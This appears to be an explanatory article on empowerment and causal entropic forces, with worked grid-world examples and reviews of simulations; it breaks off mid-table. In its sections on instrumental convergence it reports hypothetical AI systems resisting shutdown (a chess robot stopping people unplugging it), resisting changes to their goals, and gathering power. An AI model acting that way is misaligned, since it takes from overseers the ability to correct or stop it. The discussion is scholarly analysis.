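# Empowerment and causal entropic forces: the proposal that intelligence maximizes future options

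## The idea that intelligence keeps its options open

Several researchers have proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from a single drive to keep as many futures open as possible. Someone who saves part of each month's wages with no purchase in mind, for example, gives up something definite now to be able to buy many different things later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that they reach this preference without imagining how their lives would go with and without one. People also prefer to be rich, healthy and free. Salge and colleagues see a common element in these preferences, which they call preparedness. They suggest that evolution might have favoured it because an animal cannot work out how each choice will affect its survival and its offspring. It needs a simpler stand-in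 that it can judge immediately, as pain stands in for danger, and the range of things it can still do may be such a stand-in.

The proposal has taken several mathematical forms. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later sense. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a bacterium, a robot or a program. Causal entropic forces push a simulated system towards states from which it can follow many different future paths. AI safety researchers have also taken up the idea. Some worry that capable AI systems will gather options, and with them power, at people's expense. Others want to build assistants whose purpose is to widen the options of the people they serve.

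### Two forerunners

Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems), turned the idea into an ethical rule. *On Constructing a Reality* (von Foerster, 1973), a lecture on perception, ends with the imperative "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He had argued that each nervous system regulates itself and computes its own stable reality, and that a being who alone decides how to act is responsible for the result. Because people can disobey the rule, it is not evidence of how they behave. It also doesn't specify whose choices should increase. *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster's Ethical Imperative*, by Dodig-Crnkovic, quotes a later interview in which von Foerster said he wished he had addressed the rule to himself, beginning it with "Heinz".

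According to Pangaro's *Invitation to Recursioning*, von Foerster disliked the word "options" because it suggests a large number of arbitrary variants. Forty nearly identical toothpastes, for example, give a shopper many options but very little choice. Dodig-Crnkovic makes a related objection to researchers who read von Foerster's imperative as instructions for building simulated agents that maximize their future states. The objection is that people still need some way to decide which of the many choices are good, and von Foerster left that to dialogue between them.

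Programmers of board games counted options for a more practical reason, which was to help their programs win. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes an Othello program he wrote in 1980, modelled loosely on the checkers player Arthur Samuel described in 1959. The program scored each position with a weighted sum of several features and learned the weights, so a feature with no effect on winning would end up with a weight of zero. The program improved greatly when Hibbard added a feature for the number of moves open to it minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and human players often found that they had only one or two legal moves.

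The weight on that feature could have fallen to zero but didn't, which is decent evidence that having options helps a player win at Othello. This isn't evidence that options are enough by themselves, because Hibbard's program learned the value of a move from its effect on winning. Half of the feature rewards taking options away from the opponent, and Hibbard expects a goal-driven AI system to treat its competitors the same way.

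### Three claims and what would test them

Someone who finds the proposal attractive may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

The descriptive claim is that intelligent creatures act to keep their options open. Salge and colleagues put forward a limited version: organisms with no specific goal at the moment behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment, whether or not they compute it. Knowing how many options each situation leaves would support the claim if it predicted which situations people or animals choose better than assuming curiosity or a liking for food and safety did. Creatures that gave up options for no gain would count against it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently and digests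 part of its own brain. Brains and mobility take energy to maintain, and the sea squirt does better without them. A defender of the limited version can reply that the larva had a specific goal. Defenders could say the same about almost any lost option, so a fair experiment has to establish the subject's goal beforehand or give it none.

The sufficiency claim is that a drive for future options is enough, with no other goal, to produce intelligent behaviour. Researchers can test this by building an agent with only that drive and observing what it does. Salge and colleagues report that empowerment-driven agents can balance a pole and find the central places in a maze. These successes support the claim only if the designer did not pick tasks whose solutions happen to leave many options. An upright pole is such a solution, since it can still fall or swing in any direction. Salge and colleagues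 also accept that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not seek out a desired outcome that leaves few options. Their hypothesis about AI is therefore weaker than the sufficiency claim, proposing only that empowerment produces behaviour that is useful for a range of goals.

The convergence claim is that intelligent agents end up seeking future options whatever goals they start with. Mathematicians can help test this by taking a large set of goals and proving what share of them are best served by keeping options open. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) paraphrases the underlying idea as the claim that a rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue the thing in question. A large class of ordinary goals for which extra options are useless, or do more harm than good, would count against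 the convergence claim.

A proof that something would help with many goals does not show that many agents will pursue it, a distinction David Thorstad (2026) draws in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Agents with several values do not sacrifice all of them to whatever is most useful for one. Thorstad adds that it matters how far agents pursue something, since nearly everyone wants wages but hardly anyone tries to rule the world. His argument allows for a weak form of convergence, in which agents take easy options when nothing else is at stake, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who infers from this that AI systems would seize power.

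### Ends and means

A person can want money for what it buys or for itself. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, but that people come to desire it for its own sake, sometimes more strongly as their wish to spend it fades. He thought the same could happen with power and fame. Philosophers now distinguish final goals, which an agent values for themselves, from instrumental goals, which it values for what they lead to. Two theses about AI depend on this distinction.

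The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom, who named it, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which he argues can serve any purpose. His examples include an AI system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that cares only about making paperclips. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are easy to build. Bostrom allows some exceptions: a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis, arguing that evolved intelligence is inseparable from values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and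 flourish. This is plausible for organisms, and Bostrom also expects evolved creatures, even alien ones, to care about things like food, injury and offspring, but he claims that a mind with a different origin need not care about them.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, help with most final goals, so agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things. Tarsney includes keeping one's options open among the convergent goals that researchers have proposed. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless something counteracts them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates them with a robot that values only winning at chess. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also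 has a reason to acquire more computing power and money for chess tutors, since both would help it win. Bostrom points out that the word "drive" can mislead, because we wouldn't say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though nearly everyone who owes tax has good reason to.

The two theses are compatible, and Bostrom holds both. If every intelligent agent kept its options open as a means to its final goals, those goals would still differ as much as ever. The paperclip maker would gather steel and energy to make paperclips, and the sand counter would gather them to count sand. A universal drive to keep options open would challenge the orthogonality thesis only if becoming more intelligent itself made agents value options as an end. If all evolved animals merely happened to share a taste for options, minds without it would still be possible.

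Mill's account of money shows that a means can become an end for people. He thought this happens because people repeatedly associate money with the pleasures it buys, but an AI system need not acquire goals that way. Bostrom gives a reason to expect capable agents to resist such a change. If an agent's final goals are altered, it will do less to achieve its current ones, so it usually has reason to prevent the alteration. For example, an agent that aims to make paperclips would try to avoid becoming one that collects options for their own sake, if it could foresee the change.

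### A robot on nine tiles

A toy model makes the difference between ends and means exact. A robot stands on a floor of nine square tiles, arranged three by three, and the tile it occupies is the state. At each step it can move north, east, south or west, or stay put, the same five actions that Salge and colleagues use in a maze. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A reward function expresses a goal by assigning a number to each state, for instance 1 to the north-east corner and 0 to the other tiles.

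A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on where the robot is now, not on how it got there. On this floor every move succeeds, but on a slippery one a step north might work only nine times in ten. The agent usually tries to maximize its total discounted reward over time. A reward *n* steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

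The horizon is how many steps into the future a measure looks. It can decide which tile looks best:

| Starting tile | Tiles within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps | Within 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Middle of a side | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Centre | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the centre tile offers the most options. At four steps every tile offers the same number, so a robot that ranked tiles only by this count would have no basis for choosing between them.

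Now suppose someone picks the rewarded tile at random and tells the robot which it is only after the robot has chosen where to wait. The trip takes 1⅓ steps on average from the centre and 2 from a corner, so waiting in the centre is the robot's equivalent of saving. Until the announcement, a robot that wants options as a means and one that wants them as an end, with a horizon of one or two steps, behave identically. If the reward turns out to be in the north-east corner, the first robot goes there and stays, even though corner tiles offer the fewest options, while the second remains in the centre.

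The example also shows that convergence has a limit, because the centre is better on average across the nine goals but not for every one of them. A robot that knows it is starting on the rewarded corner has no reason to visit the centre. Theorems about power-seeking extend this kind of averaging to much larger sets of goals and environments.

### Uncertainty in bits

Counting tiles works while every move succeeds. On a slippery floor, a tile that the robot reaches once in a thousand tries should not count as much as one it can reach at will, and researchers turn to information theory for a finer measure. Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. For an outcome *X* whose possible values *x* have probabilities *p*(*x*), it is

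H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which comes to log₂ *k* for *k* equally likely outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right.

High entropy is a poor sign of control. A robot that the wind blows about at random has a very uncertain future and no say in it. Mutual information comes closer, since it is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

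I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains once *X* is known. If someone tosses a coin and rolls a die separately, the mutual information is zero. Suppose instead that a friend rolls the die out of sight and lays the coin heads up for an even number and tails up for an odd one. Seeing the coin narrows six possibilities to three, and the uncertainty about the die falls from 2.58 bits to 1.58, a gain of exactly 1 bit. If the friend lays the coin the wrong way up one time in ten, the mutual information drops to 0.53 bits.

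Mutual information is symmetric. Knowing the die removes as much uncertainty about the coin as knowing the coin removes about the die, so the quantity cannot show which influenced the other. To measure control, researchers let the agent choose its action, *X*, freely and take *Y* to be what follows. Suppose the robot on the tiles picks each of its five actions equally often. In the centre, the actions lead to five different tiles, and the mutual information between action and next tile is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, staying put and the two moves into walls all have the same result, and the mutual information falls to 1.37 bits. The robot could raise it to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, by choosing those three actions less often, so that it reached each of the three possible tiles equally often. A measure of options can therefore give different values for the same tile, depending on whether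 it uses the robot's actual behaviour or the behaviour that maximizes the mutual information.

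## Empowerment: how much an agent can affect what it will sense

In a corner of the nine-tile floor, the robot could get at most 1.58 bits of mutual information between its action and its next tile. This is the corner's empowerment with a horizon of one step. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it will later sense. Channel capacity is the most mutual information a channel allows between input and output, over all ways of choosing the input. Engineers use it to calculate how many bits a noisy telephone line can carry. For empowerment, the channel runs from the agent's muscles or motors, through the world, to its sensors.

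Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, made the biological case for empowerment, which they had proposed in 2005. They argue that an animal needs an immediate stand-in for survival because natural selection gives so little feedback. One wrong action can kill the animal, and even a whole population can try only a small fraction of the possible behaviours. They also wanted a measure that would apply in the same way to any body in any surroundings. They noticed that several familiar measures, such as sugar concentration, social rank and money, reflect how many options an agent has. A bacterium with more sugar around it lives longer and can swim to more places, a chimpanzee of higher rank has more choice of mates, and a person with more money in the bank can do more things. They guess that something like empowerment guided evolution towards useful behaviour, which later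 became fixed as drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain.

A related hypothesis is that evolution raises the empowerment of bodies themselves. Sensors and muscles use energy, so an animal wastes some of it on a sense that registers nothing the animal can affect. Salge and colleagues cite fish in permanently dark caves, whose eyes have degenerated. This is weak evidence, because the energy wasted on useless organs could explain the loss without empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues also evolved simulated sensors for an agent on a grid with a signal source at its centre. Each sensor had up to 20 detectors and reported which one picked up the strongest signal. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters that registered roughly where the source was. From 12 cells outwards, they were arcs that registered only its direction. Nobody had designed this switch, but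 the sensors were selected for their empowerment, less a small penalty for each detector. The experiment therefore shows which sensors give high empowerment but leaves open whether natural selection favours them. A better test, suggested by Salge and colleagues, would be to evolve creatures for some other purpose and see whether their empowerment rises anyway.

### The formula, on a bigger floor

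Suppose an agent in state *r* carries out a sequence of *n* actions, *A*ⁿ, and then takes a sensor reading, *S*. The *n*-step empowerment of the state is

E(r) = max I(S; Aⁿ | r),

where the maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. In most work the agent settles on a whole sequence in advance and doesn't look until it has finished. Letting it react along the way can raise the value but makes the calculation much harder.

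One way to read the formula is to imagine the agent sending a message to its future self. It picks a sequence of actions, carries it out, and later tries to tell from its sensors which one it picked. If each sequence has only one possible outcome, H(S|Aⁿ) is zero, and the agent can fail only because different sequences can lead to the same sensor reading. The mutual information then equals H(S), which is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart.

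On a larger floor, with the same five actions, a two-step horizon and a location sensor, the robot has 25 possible sequences, but many end in the same cell as another sequence. For example, going north and then east leads to the same cell as going east and then north.

| Starting place | Cells it can be in after two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 6 | 2.58 bits |
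| Middle of a corridor one cell wide | 5 | 2.32 bits |

Noise lowers these values. If the robot can set a two-way switch up or down, but the switch ends in the wrong position one time in ten, the robot's empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of the 1 bit that a reliable switch would give. This is the same value as for the coin that a friend sometimes laid the wrong way up. If the switch went wrong half the time, empowerment would be zero, because the robot's choice would make no difference.

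### Why the maximum matters

A simpler method would give every action sequence the same probability and compute the mutual information from that. On the open floor this would give 3.54 bits, a little below 3.70, because five of the 25 sequences bring the robot back to its starting cell and only one takes it two cells north. The gap can be much larger. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result while one leads somewhere else. If the agent chose every action equally often, it would nearly always get the common result, and the mutual information would be about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) But the agent has two distinct options, and if it chose the odd action half the time, the mutual information would be ln 2,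 or 0.69 nats, which is its empowerment.

Longer horizons make the problem worse. Jung and colleagues also describe a small world with a trap the agent can't escape and, next to it, a state with two possible outcomes. With a one-step horizon, equal probabilities correctly give that state two effective outcomes. With a five-step horizon, most action sequences lead into the trap, so equal probabilities give only 1.14, while the maximized value is still two.

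A drawback is that empowerment counts everything an agent could do, including things it would never choose. Klyubin and colleagues intended this, and compare it to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell of its body. Effective empowerment, a later variant, drops the maximization and uses the agent's actual behaviour.

### Calculating it

With noise, counting outcomes no longer works, and researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, named after two information theorists who published it in 1972. It begins with a guess about how often to use each action sequence and improves the guess in rounds:

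1. Give every sequence the same probability.
2. Work out how often each outcome *s* would occur overall, p(s).
3. For each sequence *a*, calculate how distinctive its outcomes are, d(a) = Σ p(s|a) ln [p(s|a) / p(s)].
4. Average the values of d(a), weighted by the probabilities of the sequences. This is the mutual information in nats. Stop if it has hardly changed since the last round.
5. Multiply the probability of each sequence by e to the power d(a), divide them all by their total so that they add up to 1 again, and return to step 2.

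With the 100 actions, each of the 99 equivalent ones has a distinctiveness of ln(1/0.99), or 0.01, and the odd one has ln 100, or 4.6. Step 5 therefore leaves the probabilities of the 99 almost unchanged and multiplies the odd one's by 100, from 0.01 to 1. After the division, the odd action has a probability of one half and the other 99 share the rest. One round is enough because each action's outcome is certain.

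The algorithm needs more rounds when outcomes are noisy. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp only half the time, and the lamp never lights otherwise. If the agent is equally likely to press or not press, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. One round lowers the probability of pressing to 46 per cent and raises the information to 0.317 bits. With further rounds, these values approach 40 per cent and 0.322 bits. The algorithm shifts probability towards not pressing because the outcome of not pressing is certain.

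Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many possible action sequences. Five actions over ten steps give nearly ten million sequences, and in the version that Jung and colleagues used, the computation in each round grows with the square of that number. They also included continuous quantities such as angles, so the sum in step 3 became an integral, which they approximated by drawing 200 random outcomes for each sequence. This worked in simulation but was too slow for a robot that has to decide in real time.

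Variational methods avoid listing the sequences. The researcher trains a neural network to guess, from the outcome, which actions the agent took. The entropy of the actions, plus the average logarithm of the probability the network gives to the actual actions, can never exceed the mutual information. The researcher can therefore raise this sum by improving both the network's guesses and the choice of actions. For the unreliable switch, a network that gives its guess a probability of 90 per cent, which is how often it is right, recovers the full 0.53 bits. If it gives the same guess only 80 per cent, it gets 0.48. But a low value may mean either that the agent has little control or that the network guesses badly.

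Gaussian-channel methods instead simplify the world by treating the outcome as a linear function of the actions plus bell-curve noise. They also limit the total power of the actions, since an agent that could push arbitrarily hard could drown out any noise. The problem then splits into independent directions in which the agent can move the outcome. A direction with gain *g* (how strongly the actions affect it, relative to the noise) and power *P* contributes ½ log₂(1 + gP) bits. A standard engineering method called water-filling finds the best way to divide the power among the directions. If one direction has a gain of 4 and another a gain of 1, the first 0.75 units of power all go to the stronger direction, and the two share any further power equally. The method is fast, but Salge and colleagues warn that it blurs abrupt changes, such as coming within reach of an object the agent can push.

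### Going where the options are

Empowerment gives each state a value, and an agent usually uses these values greedily to choose its actions. It predicts where each available action would take it, calculates the empowerment there, and picks the action that leads to the highest value, or the highest expected value if the result is uncertain. It then repeats this from its new state.

On the nine tiles with a horizon of one step, a greedy robot in a corner moves to a side tile, then to the centre, and stays there. The distribution that achieves capacity at the centre gives each of the five actions a probability of one fifth, so a robot that chose its actions from it would leave the centre four times out of five. The distribution is used only to measure what the robot could do. Jung and colleagues compare an empowered agent to a goalkeeper facing a penalty, who waits in the middle of the goal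 to be able to dive to either side.

In the original 2005 experiment, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv computed the five-step empowerment of every cell in a ten-by-ten maze. According to Salge and colleagues, the values ranged from 3.46 bits, which corresponds to 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to 46. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, even though an agent that looks only five steps ahead has no direct information about most of it. The calculation works as a guide to the whole maze when the maze is much the same everywhere, but it can't account for anything unusual beyond those five steps, such as a pit or a movable object.

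The same researchers put a box in the middle of an open floor and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position. Without a box, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. With a box that the agent could push but not sense, every cell had this same empowerment. When the agent could also sense the box, empowerment rose near it, because two routes to the same cell might leave the box in different places and now counted as different outcomes. An immovable box lowered the empowerment of nearby cells by blocking the agent's path, and did so by the same amount whether or not the agent could sense it.

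Jung and colleagues found something similar in a simulated taxi that could drive around a five-by-five grid, pick up a passenger and drop them off. The taxi's empowerment over three steps was higher around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, around the destination, because picking up and dropping off had an effect only there. A paid driver would head for the same places, although the calculation included no fare.

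### Swinging up a pendulum

Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment on a standard exercise in control engineering, balancing a pole on a cart. Their agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and they measured its empowerment by how well ten pushes in a row could determine the pole's final angle. If the pole started at rest, empowerment was highest when it stood upright and dropped suddenly to zero beyond a certain lean, where no sequence of pushes could keep it from falling. The greedy agent kept the pole balanced.

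A pole that leaned slightly while swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one. A researcher could place the pole in such a state, but the agent could not reach and hold one with its own pushes, so it balanced the pole upright instead. A greedy agent's behaviour depends on which empowered states it can reach and hold, as well as on which state has the most empowerment.

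Jung and colleagues set a harder problem, a pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in one go and had to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Their agent chose among five levels of torque (turning force) and looked ahead three steps of 0.2 seconds each, too short a time to foresee the whole manoeuvre. It still swung the pendulum up, by nearly the same path as a controller that had calculated the fastest way to the top, and held it there for the rest of a 20-second run. In another simulation, a greedy agent kept a bicycle from falling for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and some of its failures began from positions where no rider could have succeeded.

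Like the balanced pole, the solutions to these tasks leave many options open. Jung and colleagues call the tasks survival problems, where the aim is to avoid states in which actions no longer matter, such as when a bicycle has fallen over. They concede that empowerment would not hold the pendulum at an oblique angle, a task they consider unnatural. But much intelligent behaviour aims at outcomes that are no more natural, so the sufficiency claim remains in doubt.

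Jung and colleagues also tested an agent that started with no knowledge of the pendulum's physics. It chose actions by estimated empowerment, with a bonus for actions whose effects it could not yet predict, and settled into steady behaviour after three practice episodes. A standard learning program whose goal was to bring the pendulum upright took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states, and ended up slightly better at the task. Some of the empowerment agent's advantage in speed must have come from the way it predicted movements. It used a smooth statistical model that generalized from a few examples, while the standard program had to visit the cells of a grid one by one.

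### Stairs, bridges and lava

The earlier agents moved around worlds that others had laid out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, asked whether the same drive would lead an agent to rebuild its surroundings. They simulated a small block world inspired by the game Minecraft. The agent could move in four directions, take or place a block on any of six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. These twelve actions allow about 15 quadrillion sequences of 15 steps. Before each move, the program tried 1,000 random sequences from each possible next state and counted the different places where the agent ended up. This sampling misses places that few sequences reach and makes the agent's behaviour partly random.

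The researchers placed three kinds of agent on a bed of earth three blocks long, three wide and five deep, and let each act for 1,000 turns. An agent that could climb steps one block high usually dug down and used the blocks to build something like a staircase, so that it could reach the upper levels of its world. An agent that could fly dug out the middle and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was. All three ran the same program, so the differences in what they built came from their bodies.

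If the agent that stayed put dug a hole and dropped in, it could never get out, and the greedy rule kept it on the surface. Oddly, its empowerment there still included all the places it could fall to, which it would never visit. The measure gives an option that an agent can use only once, and loses most of its others by using, as much weight as one it can use every day. Other researchers have proposed counting only the states from which the agent could return.

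Salge and colleagues then added lava, which killed any agent that came next to it. Death ends an agent's influence and so reduces its empowerment to zero. When a stream of lava cut the agent off from most of its world, it usually fetched a block, placed it over the stream and crossed. It only chose the best next state each time, using a 15-step forecast, though to an observer it would seem to have planned a bridge. When lava spread across the whole floor, the agents most often put down a block and stood on it. Others dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

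This is the best evidence in these early experiments that a drive for options can produce something resembling foresight. A program with a penalty for touching lava would also have survived, as Salge and colleagues say, but the penalty would not have led it to go on and dig tunnels. The agents were helped considerably, though, by a perfect model of the world, including exactly how the lava would spread. The program also compared outcomes only by the agent's location, so the agents' drive for options was only a drive for mobility.

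### How universal is it?

Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment universal because its definition is the same for a bacterium, a robot and a bank customer. But to calculate it, someone has to specify the agent's sensors, actions and time horizon, and these choices can completely change the agent's behaviour.

In the box experiments, an agent is drawn to a movable box only if it can sense the box. But more sensing isn't always better. If an agent could sense every action it had ever taken, as Salge and colleagues imagine, each sequence of actions would lead to a different reading, and every state would have the same, maximal empowerment. A long horizon can also give every state the same empowerment. The nine tiles became indistinguishable at four steps, and in the ten-by-ten maze an agent that looked 100 steps ahead could reach any cell from any other, so its empowerment would be 6.64 bits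 everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so powerful that they had to act through limited mortals to find anything worth doing. A very short horizon is no better, since an agent that looks one step ahead takes account only of the walls right next to it.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its present position. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* distinguishes context-free empowerment, which averages over the states the world might be in, from context-dependent empowerment, which an agent needs for choosing actions. Salge and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows its coordinates, but none if it has no idea where it is, because then it can't connect any later sensor reading with the move it made.

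Changing the available actions can reverse the result. In the Gaussian-channel version of the pendulum, Salge and colleagues found that the upright position was attractive when the motor was weak. With a stronger motor, a new peak of empowerment appeared at the bottom, and the pendulum stayed hanging there. This makes sense because starting from the top matters less when the motor can lift the pendulum directly. But the theory's best-known success therefore depends on a weak motor. Jung and colleagues also simulated an acrobot, a two-part gymnast with a motor only at the hips, which swung up into a handstand and stayed there. One of its three actions was a balancing routine that the researchers had designed using standard engineering methods. The routine worked only very close to a handstand, so the agent had to get there by itself, but it did not invent the balancing.

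Continuous problems need a noise level too. With very little noise, every outcome counts as distinct and all states have nearly maximal empowerment. With a lot of noise, the agent can't tell its actions apart. Jung and colleagues set the noise and the time step separately for each problem by trial and error, and chose the shortest horizon that had the desired effect. This weakens their claim that the agents found the goal without being told, because although the agents got no reward for standing upright, the researchers adjusted the settings until they saw the behavior they hoped for.

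A defender could answer that an animal doesn't choose its sensors and muscles, so it is a strength of the theory if empowerment predicts different behaviour for different bodies, as with the climbing and flying agents. The horizon is harder to defend, because the body doesn't determine it. Klyubin and colleagues call it the main free variable. In their example, a predator chasing prey loses options in the short term by using time and energy, but gains them in the long term by eating. They argue that with a long enough horizon, empowerment also covers the pursuit of specific targets. This flexibility makes the descriptive claim difficult to test, because a researcher who can pick the horizon after watching an animal can call both chasing and refusing to chase empowerment-seeking. A prediction would count as evidence only if the researcher had fixed the horizon beforehand.

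### Several agents at once

An agent's options often depend on what others do. Salge and colleagues mention earlier simulations in which one agent could gain empowerment only at another's expense, and others in which selfish agents all did well. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) developed a method for calculating empowerment in groups of agents whose movement is continuous. Each agent treats the effects of the others' actions on its own future as noise. It uses water-filling to find the best way to distribute its power, the others do the same in response, and the calculation repeats until no agent can gain by changing alone. An egoistic agent then acts to raise its own empowerment, while an altruistic agent acts to raise the empowerment of another agent chosen by the researchers.

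Shah and colleagues' simplest system was a pair of pendulums, each with its own motor, with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent sensed only its own pendulum's angle, and the horizon was 1.3 seconds. They varied the strength of both motors. When one egoistic agent was much stronger than the other, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the two were about equally strong, both could stand upright at once, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would have had. When the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand one reached the top in many cases where its own motor was too weak, and a stronger helper made this possible in more cases.

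Dominance and cooperation thus came from the same objective, and which one appeared depended on the agents' relative strength. Neither agent had a goal concerning the other. The stronger one held its neighbour down as a side effect of keeping control of its own angle, and an agent helped the other only when the researchers had changed its objective.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. With no other drive, the flock soon moved in a single direction and average empowerment fell, because agents that follow their neighbours have little control over their own heading. When each agent could also steer to increase its empowerment, the flock formed a band containing two streams that moved in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In an earlier simulation by Charlesworth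 and Turner, agents that tried to maximize the number of different views they might see instead gathered into an aligned flock, much like birds. The two models differ in several ways, but Shah and colleagues stress the choice of sensor, because an agent that senses its own heading preserves different options from one that senses the scene around it.

In a last variation, 99 agents acted to raise the empowerment of a single leader. They aligned with one another, giving up their own freedom of direction, while the leader travelled the opposite way.

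## Causal entropic forces: four simulations and the dispute over them

Empowerment comes from information theory. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) reached a similar idea from thermodynamics, the physics of heat, in *Causal Entropic Forces*. They proposed a force that pushes a system towards states from which many different future paths are possible. In their simulations, a hanging pole swung upright and stayed there, and discs appeared to use a tool and to cooperate. The results attracted a lot of attention, some of it hostile. One critic argued that the formula should give zero force in the simplest simulation.

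### From states to paths

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because of an ordinary entropic force. Rubber consists of long chain molecules, and a chain has far more crumpled shapes than straight ones. Heat jostles the chain randomly from shape to shape, so it nearly always ends up crumpled, and its ends draw closer as if something were pulling them together. Each exact shape is a microstate. A macrostate is a group of microstates that fit a coarser description, such as all the shapes whose ends are a certain distance apart. The force is F = T∇S, where *T* is the temperature, *S* is the entropy of the macrostate, and ∇S gives the direction in which entropy increases fastest and how steeply it increases.

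Wissner-Gross and Freer changed what counts as a microstate. In their version, a microstate is a whole path, meaning everything the system does between now and the horizon, τ. A macrostate is the set of all paths that start from the same present state. Causal path entropy is the entropy of these paths:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

Here *X* is the present state, Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t) from its starting point x(0), and the integral adds up the contributions of all possible paths. This is the usual entropy formula with paths as the outcomes, except that it uses natural logarithms and a physical constant, k_B, that converts the result into the units of thermodynamics. The causal entropic force at the present state X₀ is

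F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ).

The causal path temperature, T_c, sets the strength of the force but doesn't affect which states have the highest path entropy. The horizon can change both. Wissner-Gross and Freer say that these two free parameters determine the force completely, but a simulation also depends on other choices, including where the walls are, how much randomness there is and which parts of the system the force acts on.

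The force vanishes in three cases. On an endless, featureless floor, every place offers the same futures, so no direction leads to more of them. If the time horizon is zero, there are no future paths that could differ. If the system and its surroundings are both deterministic, each state leads to exactly one path, so the path entropy is zero.

To create random paths, Wissner-Gross and Freer assumed that a source of heat at temperature T_r gives the forced parts of the system a random kick at short, regular intervals. They then derived a second formula for the force on part *j* of the system:

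F_j = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t),

where f_j(0) is the first kick on a path. The force points in the average direction of these first kicks, after weighting each one by the diversity of the paths that follow it. In these hypothetical futures the system only drifts about at random and doesn't follow any plan.

Random jostling produces ordinary entropic forces, so they need no foresight. A causal entropic force depends on paths the system has not taken yet, so something has to predict those paths. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could do this by learning a model of its world and sampling possible futures from it.

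### A line of five cells

Suppose a robot stands on a line of five cells. At each step it can move left, stay or move right, and each move the walls permit is equally likely. The horizon is two steps.

From the centre, the robot has three equally likely moves at both steps, wherever it goes first, so the path entropy is twice log₂ 3, or 3.17 bits. From the end of the line, it has only two equally likely moves at the first step, which give 1 bit. It is then equally likely to be at the end, with two moves, or in the next cell, with three. The second step therefore adds 1.29 bits on average, for a total of 2.29 bits.

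| Starting cell | Possible paths | Path entropy | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9 | 3.17 bits | 2.32 bits |
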